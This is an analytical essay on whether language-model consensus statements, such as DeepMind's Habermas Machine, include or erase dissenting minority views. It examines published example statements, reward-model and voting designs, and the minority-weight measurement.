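# Do machine-generated consensus statements include or erase minority positions?

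## How a model writes a statement for a divided group

A machine-generated consensus statement is a short text that a language model writes from a group's opinions and that every member should be able to endorse. The idea grew out of deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reason together before they decide. Countries such as France, Canada and Iceland have put this into practice through citizens' assemblies, in which a small, randomly selected group of residents discusses a public question and tries to agree on an answer. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and some participants influence the discussion more than others. A language model can turn everyone's written opinions into a draft within seconds.

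Groups that want a consensus statement usually disagree. If three people out of five favour a policy and two oppose it, the easiest way to please most of the group is to write down what the three think. Researchers and critics dispute whether machine-generated statements include or erase the views of the other two.

Much of the evidence comes from two systems built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) presented the first in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented the second, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Both systems run on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model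 far behind anything in use in 2026, so their results are dated. The design is less dated, since one could build the same machine from ordinary prompted chatbots, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

### The 2022 system

The researchers first wrote 152 questions about British public life, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, and filtered the results by hand, leaving 2,922. They removed nonsense and jargon, along with questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially where the discussion might affect a legally protected group more than others. The minorities in these experiments are therefore people who disagree with the majority on issues such as sugar taxes or railway ownership, and the results are a poor guide to disputes about one side's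 rights.

DeepMind recruited UK-based participants online and put them in groups of four or five. Each person first rated a "position statement", the question turned into an assertion ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"), on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This recorded each person's position before the model wrote anything. Everyone then had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.

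The researchers put the opinions into a prompt that presented them as the views of a citizens' jury and ended where the jury's agreed view should follow. Chinchilla, a language model, continued the text by writing that view. It did this badly at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on earlier machine-written statements that participants had rated as well written. They ignored how many people had agreed with those statements because they wanted the model to keep producing a variety of stances. A later step would find the ones people were likely to agree with.

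For each question, the model wrote 16 candidate statements. It received the opinions in a new random order each time, partly so that an opinion's place in the list would matter less.

A second fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla, the personalised reward model, then scored the candidates. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a number for how much that person is likely to agree. It learned to give the preferred statement the higher score, using pairs of statements that the same participant had rated more than one point apart. With five people and 16 candidates, it makes 80 predictions. The writing model receives all the opinions together and may blend them or leave one out, but the reward model takes them one at a time, so a minority member's opinion counts separately at this step.

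In the last step, a selection rule combined each candidate's scores into one figure and picked the candidate with the highest. The main version of the system used the utilitarian rule, which takes the average. The researchers also tried the maximin rule, which uses only the least satisfied person's score, and the Nash rule, which multiplies the scores together. Participants read the winning statement, mixed in with statements from rival versions of the system, and rated each for agreement and quality. The process ended with these ratings, and nobody could reply to the text.

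### What the Habermas Machine added

In the Habermas Machine, participants again write private opinions, usually in groups of five, but the machine returns several statements instead of one, and the participants rate and rank them. Each person then privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write a new set of statements, which the group ranks in a second vote. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised winner. One question takes about 15 minutes, and a session covers three.

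The participants never talked to one another or read one another's opinions. Professional mediators call this arrangement a caucus, in which the mediator sees each party alone and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the proposals.

Each vote among the participants follows a simulated election inside the machine. The writing model again produces 16 candidates, and the reward model, now a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters against the writing model's 70 billion, predicts how each person would rank them. It learned from the rankings of earlier participants, which the researchers broke down into pairs and fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two statements for a given person, the probability that this person prefers A is

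e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The machine sorts the candidates by score to predict each person's ballot. It then combines the predicted ballots by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares candidates in pairs, and releases the winner. It repeats this procedure for each further statement that the group will see. The same method then counts the participants' actual ballots.

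Dissenters themselves therefore vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election based on predicted votes. If a statement suits the minority but loses that election, nobody in the group sees it.

Rankings replaced averaged scores because, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain, averaging assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with the strength of another's, and a participant who wildly overstates a dislike can pull the result their way. Rankings prevent this, but they also discard some information, since a person for whom the question is vital casts the same kind of ballot as a person who hardly cares. The Schulze method also has "independence of clones", which means that near-copies of a statement do not split the vote between them. This matters when a single model writes all the candidates, because it is apt to repeat itself.

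A voting rule can only choose among the statements it is given. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making its 16 candidate statements diverse or representative, only a check against exact duplicates. If all 16 are versions of the majority view, one of them will win, however fair the voting rule is.

The reward model can also mispredict how people would vote, and its errors may affect some people more than others. Training it on people's real preferences seems to have helped, since Tessler and colleagues found signs that their fine-tuned Chinchilla system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they had only prompted for the task.

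### Who counts as a minority

The 2024 study sorts people by how they rated the position statement beforehand. Those who agreed to any degree form one camp, those who disagreed form the other, and the smaller camp is the minority. In a group of five, the minority is one or two people. If one member chooses neutral, the other four may split evenly, which leaves no minority.

Many groups have no minority to leave out. In the main 2022 evaluation, the whole group was on the same side in about half of the rounds (a round is one question discussed by one group). Disagreement was more common in the main 2024 experiments, where members initially disagreed in 803 of 1,047 rounds, or 77 per cent. An approval figure averaged over all rounds in either study therefore includes many in which agreement was easy to reach.

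A minority in this sense is the smaller side within one small group, so whether someone is in it depends on who else is drawn into the group. Someone who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote may sit with four supporters today and four fellow opponents tomorrow. A social or demographic minority is made up of people who share, say, a religion, an ethnicity or a disability, and who are few or have little power in society at large. A wheelchair user may agree with everyone else in the group about bus fares, while the lone dissenter may belong to no such minority. The studies measure how the machine treats dissenters within a group, which does not by itself show how it treats members of social or demographic minorities.

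Some critics think that participants' votes should not all count equally. Spang and Coeckelbergh make this objection in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, an e-letter responding to the *Science* paper. If five people cast equal ballots on rent control, a tenant who may lose her home has the same weight as a homeowner with a passing opinion.

Errors in the reward model could disadvantage social minorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the model may mispredict the preferences of people from under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write most naturally in non-standard English. The system would then cast the wrong vote for them. They discuss voting rules that allow for uncertain predictions, but concede that these do not fully deal with a biased reward model. They add that the crowd-sourced training sample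 had too few people over 65.

"Dissenter" can also mean either a person who holds the minority position or a person who rejects the draft statement. Often the same person does both, but a member of the majority may reject a draft as too weak, and a member of the minority may like it. When Bakker and colleagues describe the maximin rule as serving the "most dissenting" member, they mean whoever agrees least with the statement, regardless of that person's position on the question.

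### Inclusion, influence and acceptance

A consensus statement can "include" a minority in at least three senses. Textual inclusion means a reader can find the minority's conclusion, or its reasons, in the statement. Influence means the statement would have been different without the minority's opinions or critiques. Acceptance means minority members say they agree with the statement.

In an invented example, five residents discuss whether their town should close its high street to cars. Four support the closure. The fifth, Martin, runs a hardware shop and opposes it because his customers cannot carry bags of cement to a bus stop.

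Suppose first that the statement reads, "We would close the street to cars. Some traders fear for customers with heavy goods, but cleaner air matters more." Martin's reason is in the text, so this is textual inclusion, but the other four would have reached the same conclusion without him. Even the sentence about traders may not come from his opinion, since a model trained on many planning disputes might add it whatever he wrote. Checking this would require generating the statement again without his opinion.

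Or suppose that the first draft says the closure "will help every shop in town". Martin objects to this in his critique, and the revised statement says "most shops". He has influenced the wording but not the conclusion, and nobody reading the new version could tell that anyone opposed the closure, let alone why. Evidence that critiques alter statements therefore does not show whether they alter the conclusion or only the wording.

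A third version of the statement praises clean air and new benches, recommends the closure, and does not mention heavy goods. Martin marks it "somewhat agree". He may like the benches, or he may think he had a fair hearing and lost. The study records his agreement even though the statement leaves out his view.

Each of the three needs different evidence. To check textual inclusion, one can read the statements beside the opinions. To check influence, one needs to compare the group statement with one written without the minority's contribution, or compare the first statement with the revised one. The 2024 study makes such comparisons with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tessler and colleagues embedded a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question, then measured where every opinion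 and group statement fell along the line between them.

From these positions they estimated the minority weight, the share of a statement's stance that comes from minority opinions. It measures where a statement falls between yes and no, so it cannot show whether the statement mentions Martin's cement. In the later paper, the same team calls the measure imperfect because common ground often consists of a new framing that no mixture of the original opinions would produce.

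Acceptance is hard to interpret because some of the measures used in the experiments only compare statements with each other. The rating question, "do you personally agree with this statement?", lets Martin say no. In a ranking, he has to put some statement first even if he dislikes them all, and his final choice between the first winner and the revised winner shows only which of the two he minds less.

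Tessler and colleagues themselves suggest that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", without holding the view it expresses. The 2026 paper takes its idea of common ground from linguistics, where the term covers what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, and so think it more objective than it is. If so, a dissenter's agreement partly reflects trust in the machine's supposed neutrality, and is weaker evidence that the statement treats the dissenter's view fairly.

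### The two claims

The summary of the paper on the Habermas Machine says that the machine did not simply appeal to the majority, but "prominently incorporated dissenting voices into the group statements". The abstract is a little more guarded and says that successful statements did this "while respecting the majority position". The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, an article on the study, goes further and describes a system designed to ensure that the final text includes all viewpoints, including those of the minority. The paper does not make that claim, and nothing in the pipeline guarantees it. The machine looks for the statement that the group will rank highest, so a minority view is included only to the extent that it helps a candidate statement win.

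The opposing worry is that such texts politely restate the majority view. A statement could open with "we", acknowledge a concern or two, and then recommend what most of the group already wanted. Bakker and colleagues saw part of this danger in their own work, warning that somebody might present a machine-written consensus as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority, or use it to justify otherwise unwarranted actions. Political theorists have since objected to the aim as well as the output. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design of the Habermas Machine overrates agreement and reduces participants to producing and grading opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, asks what kind of agreement a consensus generator yields and whether it is morally inclusive.

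The form of the statement partly explains this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues distinguish statements of shared belief ("We believe ABC") from statements that report both agreement and disagreement ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y"), and they put the 2024 outputs in the first class. A similar system could write the second kind, which would state Martin's objection separately. When the model writes as "we" for the whole group, it has to either turn his objection into a reservation that the other four can share or drop it.

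The two claims can both be true of the same statement. A statement might spend half its length on the hardware shop and its customers, entirely because of Martin, and still recommend closing the street. The authors could fairly say that it incorporated a dissenting voice, and a critic could fairly say that the majority got its way. They disagree most over whether the minority influences the conclusion. If the recommendation stays the same when researchers remove the minority's opinions and critiques, the worry is largely right, however generous the wording. If the recommendation changes, or gains conditions that the majority had not asked for, the authors' claim holds for the substance of the statement as well as its wording.

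## What published statements do with a dissenting opinion

Bakker and colleagues print a few of their system's statements beside the opinions used to generate them, so readers can compare the two. One example is for the question "Should the government subsidize house prices?"

Four of the five participants supported subsidies, with conditions. Participant 1 thought they made sense if the budget allowed, after priorities such as the National Health Service. Participant 2 wanted them as part of a policy of housing for everyone, provided recipients were in full employment and earned above a minimum. Participant 3 thought many people struggling to buy a home would welcome the help, but wanted to restrict it to people in work who claimed no benefits. Participant 5 supported subsidies if wages stayed so low compared with house prices, since high rents made it hard to save for a deposit.

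Participant 4 opposed government interference in house prices, arguing that prices find their own level and that interference would cause many problems. The participant said people would come to expect help in every part of life and lose the incentive to work hard and save, when owning a home should be the reward for doing so.

The statement the system chose begins, "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices." The remaining four sentences are participant 3's opinion, word for word. The model did not change the pronouns, so the statement switches from "we" to "I," as in "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle."

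Participant 4's conclusion and reasons are both missing from the statement. The line about idleness resembles the worry about incentives, but participant 3 wrote it as a reason to restrict the subsidy, not to refuse it. The conditions also came from a supporter, though an outside reader could mistake them for a compromise with a sceptic.

The statement also leaves out the other supporters' reasons, including participant 1's budget and participant 5's point about wages, so it presents one person's opinion as the view of all five. Participant 4 still loses the most, because the other four at least get the conclusion they wanted.

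Five rival versions of the system represented participant 4's reasons no better. Chinchilla with a few examples in its prompt copied participant 2 almost verbatim. With no examples it wrote, "No. The government should not subsidize house prices", which adopts the lone opponent's conclusion without any of the reasons. A smaller fine-tuned model wrote a statement supporting subsidies partly because they would reduce the number of empty properties, a reason no participant had given. Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from the questions that divided a group. They do not report the participants' ratings of it, so it is unclear whether participant 4 strongly disliked the statement or tolerated it.

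The citizens' jury prompt may explain some of this, because it described the jury as having reached its view "After a good debate". No debate had taken place, but the natural continuation of such a sentence is a text in which nobody still disagrees.

### Copying one participant

The Habermas Machine also sometimes copied a single participant's opinion. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, chose three questions on different topics from its public dataset. For each question, they print the opinions, the machine's original statement, and statements they generated with four other methods using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

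One question was whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker. All five participants wanted good or closer relations, and the machine returned one person's reasoning nearly unchanged, leaving out everyone else's. Since this group had no minority, copying does not specifically exclude dissenters. In a divided group, whether a dissenter's view is included depends on whose opinion the machine copies. None of the Llama statements copies a participant like this, so the fault may be specific to Chinchilla.

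Another question was whether it is okay to use animals for food. All four participants accepted that it is, but they disagreed about farming. One called farming unethical on the whole and wanted many of its methods banned. The machine returned a different participant's opinion, cutting only the words "I think that" from one sentence. That participant had written that we should "continue to improve the welfare" of animals raised for food. The word "continue" implies that farming is already on the right course, which the critic had denied.

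### Keeping the reasons and dropping the conclusion

Some statements mention the dissenter's point but conclude against it. Bakker and colleagues give an example, also drawn at random from divisive questions, about whether to lower road speed limits. The model received three opinions. One participant said yes, because slower driving saves fuel, cuts pollution and tyre dust, and prevents deaths. Another thought the limits were mainly fine. The third wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce and better enforce some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas.

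The statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." After a "however", it calls for stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and for more education about the effects of speeding on fuel efficiency and pollution. The first participant's reasons appear, but as support for teaching drivers about speed instead of making them slow down. The "however" introduces enforcement, which was the third participant's idea, though it seems to signal a turn towards the other side. Two of the three participants wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement doesn't call for lowering any. The 2022 statement on smoking at home is structured similarly, supporting a ban in public places before rejecting one at home.

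Blair and Larson's third question was "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Two participants said yes and two said no. The fifth thought that most Western countries were doing comparatively well beside Russia and China. The Habermas Machine's statement agrees with the two who said no. It says that democracy "is in danger worldwide and may never reach its full potential" and that the West has "poor democratic values". The optimistic view appears only in the words "even though democracy is spreading worldwide", and the same sentence claims that "the loud voices of minority groups" are overshadowing this progress.

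Only one participant had complained about minority groups. The machine included that complaint in a statement written as "we", although three of the five participants had expressed a more hopeful view of democracy than the statement does. A consensus statement can therefore favor a minority's view over the majority's. This one looks more balanced than it is because it introduces hopeful points with "although" and "even though", then contradicts them in the main clauses.

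### Granting a condition

One of Blair and Larson's four methods was a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, based on code that DeepMind released. Llama wrote the statements and also used the participants' opinions to write critiques on their behalf. On the use of animals for food, this version produced a statement that emphasises "the need to prohibit inhumane farming practices".

The prohibition favors the critic of farming, because it goes further than any of the other three participants had asked. Two of them wanted animals to be well kept or their welfare to improve, and the third had not mentioned welfare. The text alone is not enough to tell whether the critic's opinion caused this.

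Here the conciliatory wording hides a success for the minority. The same sentence says the prohibition "aligns with our collective commitment to animal well-being", so a reader could not tell that only one person had pressed for bans. The statement also doesn't quite answer the question. It acknowledges that humans "have traditionally used animals for food", whereas all four participants had accepted the practice.

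### Retreating to a vaguer claim

On democracy, the prompted version did not say whether we are living in a golden age, so optimists and pessimists could both sign it. It called the idea "complex and contentious", said that democracy had made progress in many places, and added that "fundamental challenges persist".

The statement still leans towards the pessimists. It mentions progress in a clause beginning with "while", but it lists the challenges and closes with a call for reform. One of the listed challenges is "the suppression of marginalized voices". The pessimist who complained about minority groups had said nearly the opposite, that they were too loud and imposed their views on everyone else. That participant might approve of the gloomy tone and not notice that the statement reversed their complaint.

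Blair and Larson hoped that one of their methods, "finite lookahead", would reduce this kind of hedging. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it picks each token to suit the least satisfied participant, it may drift towards noncommittal wording. Finite lookahead considers several tokens at a time, which should let the model find a definite claim with suitable qualifications. But the method's statement on democracy still concludes that the situation is "complex and multifaceted".

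Vague wording may not win over dissenters anyway. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured how far people disagree about what a text means in practice. A school might ban pupils from using AI for homework, for example, and raters would judge whether a pupil may still use AI to quiz herself. If *x* is the average share of raters who think that the text permits a given case, the ambiguity score for that case is

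4*x*(1 − *x*).

The ambiguity score is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly, and a text's overall score is the average across cases. The team, which includes Bakker, expected more ambiguous statements to attract wider support, but found no such relationship in data from two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. The analysis is preliminary and used language models as raters. If the result holds for consensus statements, vague wording makes supporters less enthusiastic and wins over few dissenters.

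Newer systems also have trouble producing statements that are both agreeable and definite. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. They compared ten ways of producing a single statement across ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents and giving a policymaker something to act on. Ten deliberations is a small sample, and language models may judge representation differently from the users themselves.

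### Reporting the disagreement

Blair and Larson print ten statements on the two questions that divided participants. Some of them refer to "varying perspectives" or a "contentious" idea, but none reports who disagreed about what. Tessler and colleagues argue that the Habermas Machine's statements "need not express a singular view" and can reflect a wide range of opinions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out in a footnote that one could prompt the machine to highlight areas of disagreement instead.

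An open report of the disagreement over house prices might read, "Four of us would subsidise house prices, though we differ over who should qualify. One of us is against it, because people who expect help will have less reason to work and save." This invented version is shorter than the statement the system chose and makes clear which side was larger.

Polite wording can blur even an open report. "Some of us had reservations" would turn participant 4's flat "no" into hesitation.

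### Could a reader recover the minority view?

A simple test of whether a statement includes the minority position is to show an outsider the question and the statement, but not the opinions, and see whether they can work out what the minority concluded and its main reason. Phrases such as "we recognise" count only if they introduce something the minority actually thought. The test also needs a comparison group of readers who see only the question, because they could guess some views without the statement, such as that someone in a group of five dislikes subsidies.

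These are the results of applying the test by eye, taking the optimists as the dissenters on democracy and the critic of farming as the dissenter on animals:

| Statement | Treatment of dissent | Conclusion recoverable? | Main reason recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 2022 system | Omitted | No | No |
| Speed limits, 2022 system | Overruled | No | Yes, but attached to a different proposal |
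| Animals, Habermas Machine | Omitted | No | Barely |
| Democracy, Habermas Machine | Overruled | No | In half a clause |
| Democracy, prompted version | Vaguer claim | No | In half a clause |
| Animals, prompted version | Condition granted | Yes | Yes |
| House prices, invented version | Reported openly | Yes | Yes |

The test requires more than the participants' approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a similar demand in critiques of the Habermas Machine, which hold that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them, as well as endorse the result. Participants can at least look for their own opinions in the text. The test uses an outsider because a council that receives only the statement has no such way to check it.

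Leaving out a dissenting opinion is not always unfair to the minority. Participant 4 might have changed sides after reading a good argument, and a later statement could then properly omit the original objection. The published tables show what people thought before they saw any statement.

### How often each treatment occurs

Bakker and colleagues drew their house-price and speed-limit examples at random, so cherry-picking cannot explain them, but two examples are weak evidence of how often statements omit dissent. If only one divisive statement in ten omitted the dissent, a random draw would still pick such a statement one time in ten. Blair and Larson chose their questions for variety, and one of the three involved no real disagreement. They print the first of three runs for their own methods, and another run might have treated the same dissenter differently.

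Tessler and colleagues have broader evidence, from 155 outside raters who compared the Habermas Machine's statements with ones by human mediators. The raters judged the machine's statements better at capturing the majority's perspective. There was no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view, though the machine's had slightly more room for it, averaging 126 words against 105. The comparison does not show how often either kind of statement included the minority view, since both might do so nearly always or only occasionally.

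The failure rate could be estimated from public data. If outside readers took the recovery test on the winning statements from a random 100 of the 803 divided rounds, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

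## Whether dissenters' opinions and critiques change the text

To find out whether a contribution changed a statement, researchers have to withhold the contribution and see what difference that makes. DeepMind's team withheld opinions in a 2022 study and critiques in a 2024 study. In the 2024 study, the team also estimated how much of a statement's stance came from the minority.

Both experiments suggest that the machine responds to what participants write. But neither experiment tested withholding only the minority's words, so the evidence about dissenters in particular comes mostly from the statistical estimate.

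### Leaving out opinions

Bakker and colleagues wanted to check whether their system was popular simply because it wrote sensible, agreeable texts that almost anyone would like, whatever the group had said. They sometimes gave the model only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants, and then had all five people rate the result. If the model was using the opinions, the people whose opinions it had never received should agree less with the text.

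The excluded participants did agree less with these statements. For each one, the researchers subtracted the excluded participants' median agreement rating from the included participants' median. The average gap was 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). For writing quality, the gap was only 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.25), and the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036). The excluded participants therefore thought the statements were about as well written as the included participants did but agreed with them less, which is hard to explain if the statements were generic.

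The effect is modest, roughly what one would see if half of the excluded people had moved down one step, say from "agree" to "somewhat agree". This is unsurprising, since about half of the rounds had no minority. A person who agrees with the rest of the group loses little by being excluded, because the others have already expressed her view.

The average covers all the excluded participants, whichever side they were on, so it does not show what happens when the model never sees the dissenter's opinion. It is also hard to interpret because it uses medians, which can produce a gap even when nobody's opinion influenced the statement. For example, suppose the model ignores its input and always writes the majority's view, and in a group of five, four members rate the statement 6 and the lone dissenter rates it 2. If the researchers leave out the dissenter, the included members' median is 6 and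 the gap is 4. If they leave out one of the other four, the included ratings are 6, 6, 6 and 2. The median is still 6, the same as the excluded member's rating, so the gap is 0. Leaving out each member in turn gives an average gap of 0.8. With means, the gaps would be 4 for the dissenter and −1 for each of the others, which average 0.

In the real data this effect must be smaller, because many groups were united and many dissenters liked the statements better than this dissenter does. Still, some of the 0.47 may come from people who would have disagreed with the statement even if the model had read their opinions. The quality ratings don't rule this out, since people who disagree about a policy may well agree about how well a statement is written. A safer test would compare one person's ratings of statements written with and without that person's opinion. The 2022 data may allow this, as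 each participant rated several statements on every question.

### Withholding the critiques

In the three main cohorts of the 2024 study, which had 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people chose the revised winner over the first winner in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of final comparisons. Tessler and colleagues recognised that this preference might have little to do with the critiques, because people tend to value things they have worked on (effort justification) and they had also seen the revised statement last.

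They therefore recruited another 245 people in 50 groups, who wrote critiques as usual and then rated and ranked new statements. The machine had written some of these statements using the critiques and others without them. Effort and timing were now the same for both kinds.

After the researchers controlled for length, the groups still ranked the statements written with the critiques higher (b = 0.34, standard error 0.12). If the coefficient comes from a logistic model, like the one the team used to compare the machine with human mediators, it corresponds to a preference of about 58 to 42, which is weaker than the two-to-one preference in the main cohorts. The two comparisons differ in other ways, but effort and timing may well explain part of the earlier result.

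This is good evidence that critiques make statements more popular, but the machine received either all of a group's critiques or none, and the result describes the group's overall preference. Suppose the four supporters of closing the high street ask the machine to mention a new bus route, while Martin, the hardware dealer, asks for an exemption for deliveries. The revised statement adds the bus route but not the exemption. If the four supporters rank it higher and Martin ranks it lower, this would count in the experiment as a success for critiques.

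The overall figure is consistent with very different treatment of the minority. In the divided groups of the main cohorts, 29 per cent of members were in the minority on average. If majority members of a group with that composition preferred the informed statements 70 per cent of the time and minority members 30 per cent, the total would be 58 per cent. The total would be the same if the majority were indifferent and the minority preferred the informed statements 78 per cent of the time.

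Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects more broadly to evidence of this kind. Rankings show that a statement is acceptable, but a model could achieve that with a framing that offends nobody, even if no one has taken in anyone else's reasons. Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because both explanations, an inoffensive framing and participants taking in each other's reasons, predict the same rankings.

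Flechtner's remedy is the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after deliberating, participants rate some 20 to 40 statements of values and arguments and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations. The index is

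1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two correlations).

If two neighbours' concerns about the high street correlate at 0.8 but their rankings of the options correlate at 0.2, their gap is 0.6. The index reaches 1 when every pair's preferences are exactly as similar as their reasons. A group can stay split four to one and still reach 1, so a high score does not require the minority to give in.

The index describes people, so it cannot trace a sentence in a statement back to a dissenter, but it could provide indirect evidence. The Habermas Machine's participants never read one another's opinions, so Martin's reasons can reach his neighbours only through the group statements. If the index rose more in groups that read these statements than in groups that read unrelated ones, the statements must have conveyed something about how people's reasons relate to their conclusions.

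Flechtner also doubts that language models can predict people's rankings well, citing work by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), in which ready-made models did worse than people on the same kind of survey. This objection applies less to the Habermas Machine, whose reward model was trained on the rankings of earlier participants.

### How the researchers computed minority weight

Minority weight separates the minority from the majority, which the critique experiment's main result does not. The researchers computed their embeddings with Sentence-T5, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. The position score of an opinion or statement is how far it falls along the line from "no" to "yes". Minority weight leaves out everything else about the text, including most of what distinguishes one reason from another.

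They then modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the opinions' scores. For a group of five,

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where *s* is the statement's score, the *x*s are the opinions' scores, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minority weight is the sum of the weights on the minority's opinions. If four supporters score +1, Martin scores −1 and the statement scores 0.6, his weight is 0.2, exactly one person's share in a group of five. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each kind of split, such as four against one or three against two, and averaged the results.

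In the first statements, the minority's weight was 0.29, the same as its average share of the group. In the revised statements, it was 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. The plausible range for the revised weight is about 0.30 to 0.42, so it exceeded the minority's share of the group, though perhaps only slightly.

The position score is a rough measure of what people think. The scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their earlier ratings of the position statement, so they account for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Some of the remaining variation may come from the ratings themselves, since a single rating on a seven-point scale gives less detail than a written paragraph. In 96 per cent of cases, the group statement's score fell between those of the most extreme opinions in its group. This shows that the statements seldom went beyond the range of participants'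 views, but a statement that only repeated the majority's view would also fall within that range.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, accept that minority opinions had some influence, but object that this "only holds on average" across the experiments. An average could mislead. If half the groups split four to one and half three to two, the average minority is 30 per cent of the group. If lone dissenters had a weight of 0.05 and pairs had 0.55, the average weight would be 0.30, and the machine would look proportional even though it nearly ignored lone dissenters. The researchers behind the experiments estimated each kind of split separately, so their calculations can show whether anything like this happened.

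### What the shift from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean

If everyone in the majority scores +1 and everyone in the minority scores −1, a statement with a minority weight of *w* scores 1 − 2*w*. The first statements, with a weight of 0.29, score 0.42, and the revised ones, with a weight of 0.36, score 0.28. A statement would need a weight of 0.5 to reach the middle. On this evidence, the critique round usually moves the statement towards the minority but leaves it on the majority's side.

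The movement could also come from vaguer wording. Because the weights must add up to 1, any move away from the majority's position raises the minority's weight, whatever caused it. Suppose the first statement reads, "We would close the street to cars", and the revised one, "We would consider closing the street to cars at certain times, if a trial goes well." The revised text is less firm, so its score probably falls. But it doesn't mention Martin's cement, and a supporter with second thoughts could have prompted the change.

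This is an inference from the method, and the published weights neither confirm it nor rule it out. The table shows how two different revisions could give the same score. Its last row drops the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

| Statement | Weight on majority opinions | Weight on minority opinions | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Revised, with more minority influence | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
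| Revised, with the same balance but a third less firm | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the revised text depends less on the minority's opinions than the first statement did, but the researchers' method would give the revised text a minority weight of 0.36.

Real opinions vary in strength, which makes it possible to tell minority influence apart from vaguer wording. If the minority is influencing the statement, the text should lean further towards "no" in groups where the minority feels more strongly. If the text has only become vaguer, everyone's opinions should affect it less. A reanalysis of the public dataset could test this by letting the weights add up to less than 1.

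The measure can also miss a minority view that is plainly in the text. The 2022 statement on speed limits endorsed the current limits, but it also used one participant's worries about fuel and pollution to argue for educating drivers. A position score mostly reflects the endorsement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that the measure works poorly with new framings, and they call for more theoretical and empirical work on quantifying the perspectives in a group statement.

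Some evidence suggests that vagueness is not the whole explanation. Participants preferred the revised statements, which Tessler and colleagues take as a sign that the machine was finding "meaningful common ground" instead of moving from one side to the other. If the revisions had only moved the text towards the minority, the majority should have liked it less. Vagueness should not have made it more popular either, if the preliminary finding by Dong and colleagues that ambiguity does not attract support also applies here. But people may prefer a revised statement for other reasons, such as a corrected mistake or clearer wording, even if it has also become vaguer.

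Dong and colleagues have applied their ambiguity measure to the Habermas Machine's statements, which they sorted into eight topics with about 70 statements each. Comparing the ambiguity of first and revised statements from the same groups would directly test whether vagueness explains the rise in minority weight. If the revised statements were no more ambiguous, the rise would be much easier to credit to the minority.

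### Whose critiques caused the shift

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revised statement therefore moves towards the minority. This reading is sensible, but they infer it from the change in weights. Majority members write critiques too, and some may ask for exceptions or a softer tone. The second round of writing might also produce more qualified text by itself, because the model now has to reconcile the first winning statement with a second batch of comments.

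The paper's own summary makes a stronger claim, that the machine "demonstrably incorporated minority critiques into revised statements". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, goes further and describes the process as "ensuring that dissenting voices were mentioned". Minority weight cannot show that a statement mentions dissenting voices, and an average cannot guarantee that any particular dissenter was included.

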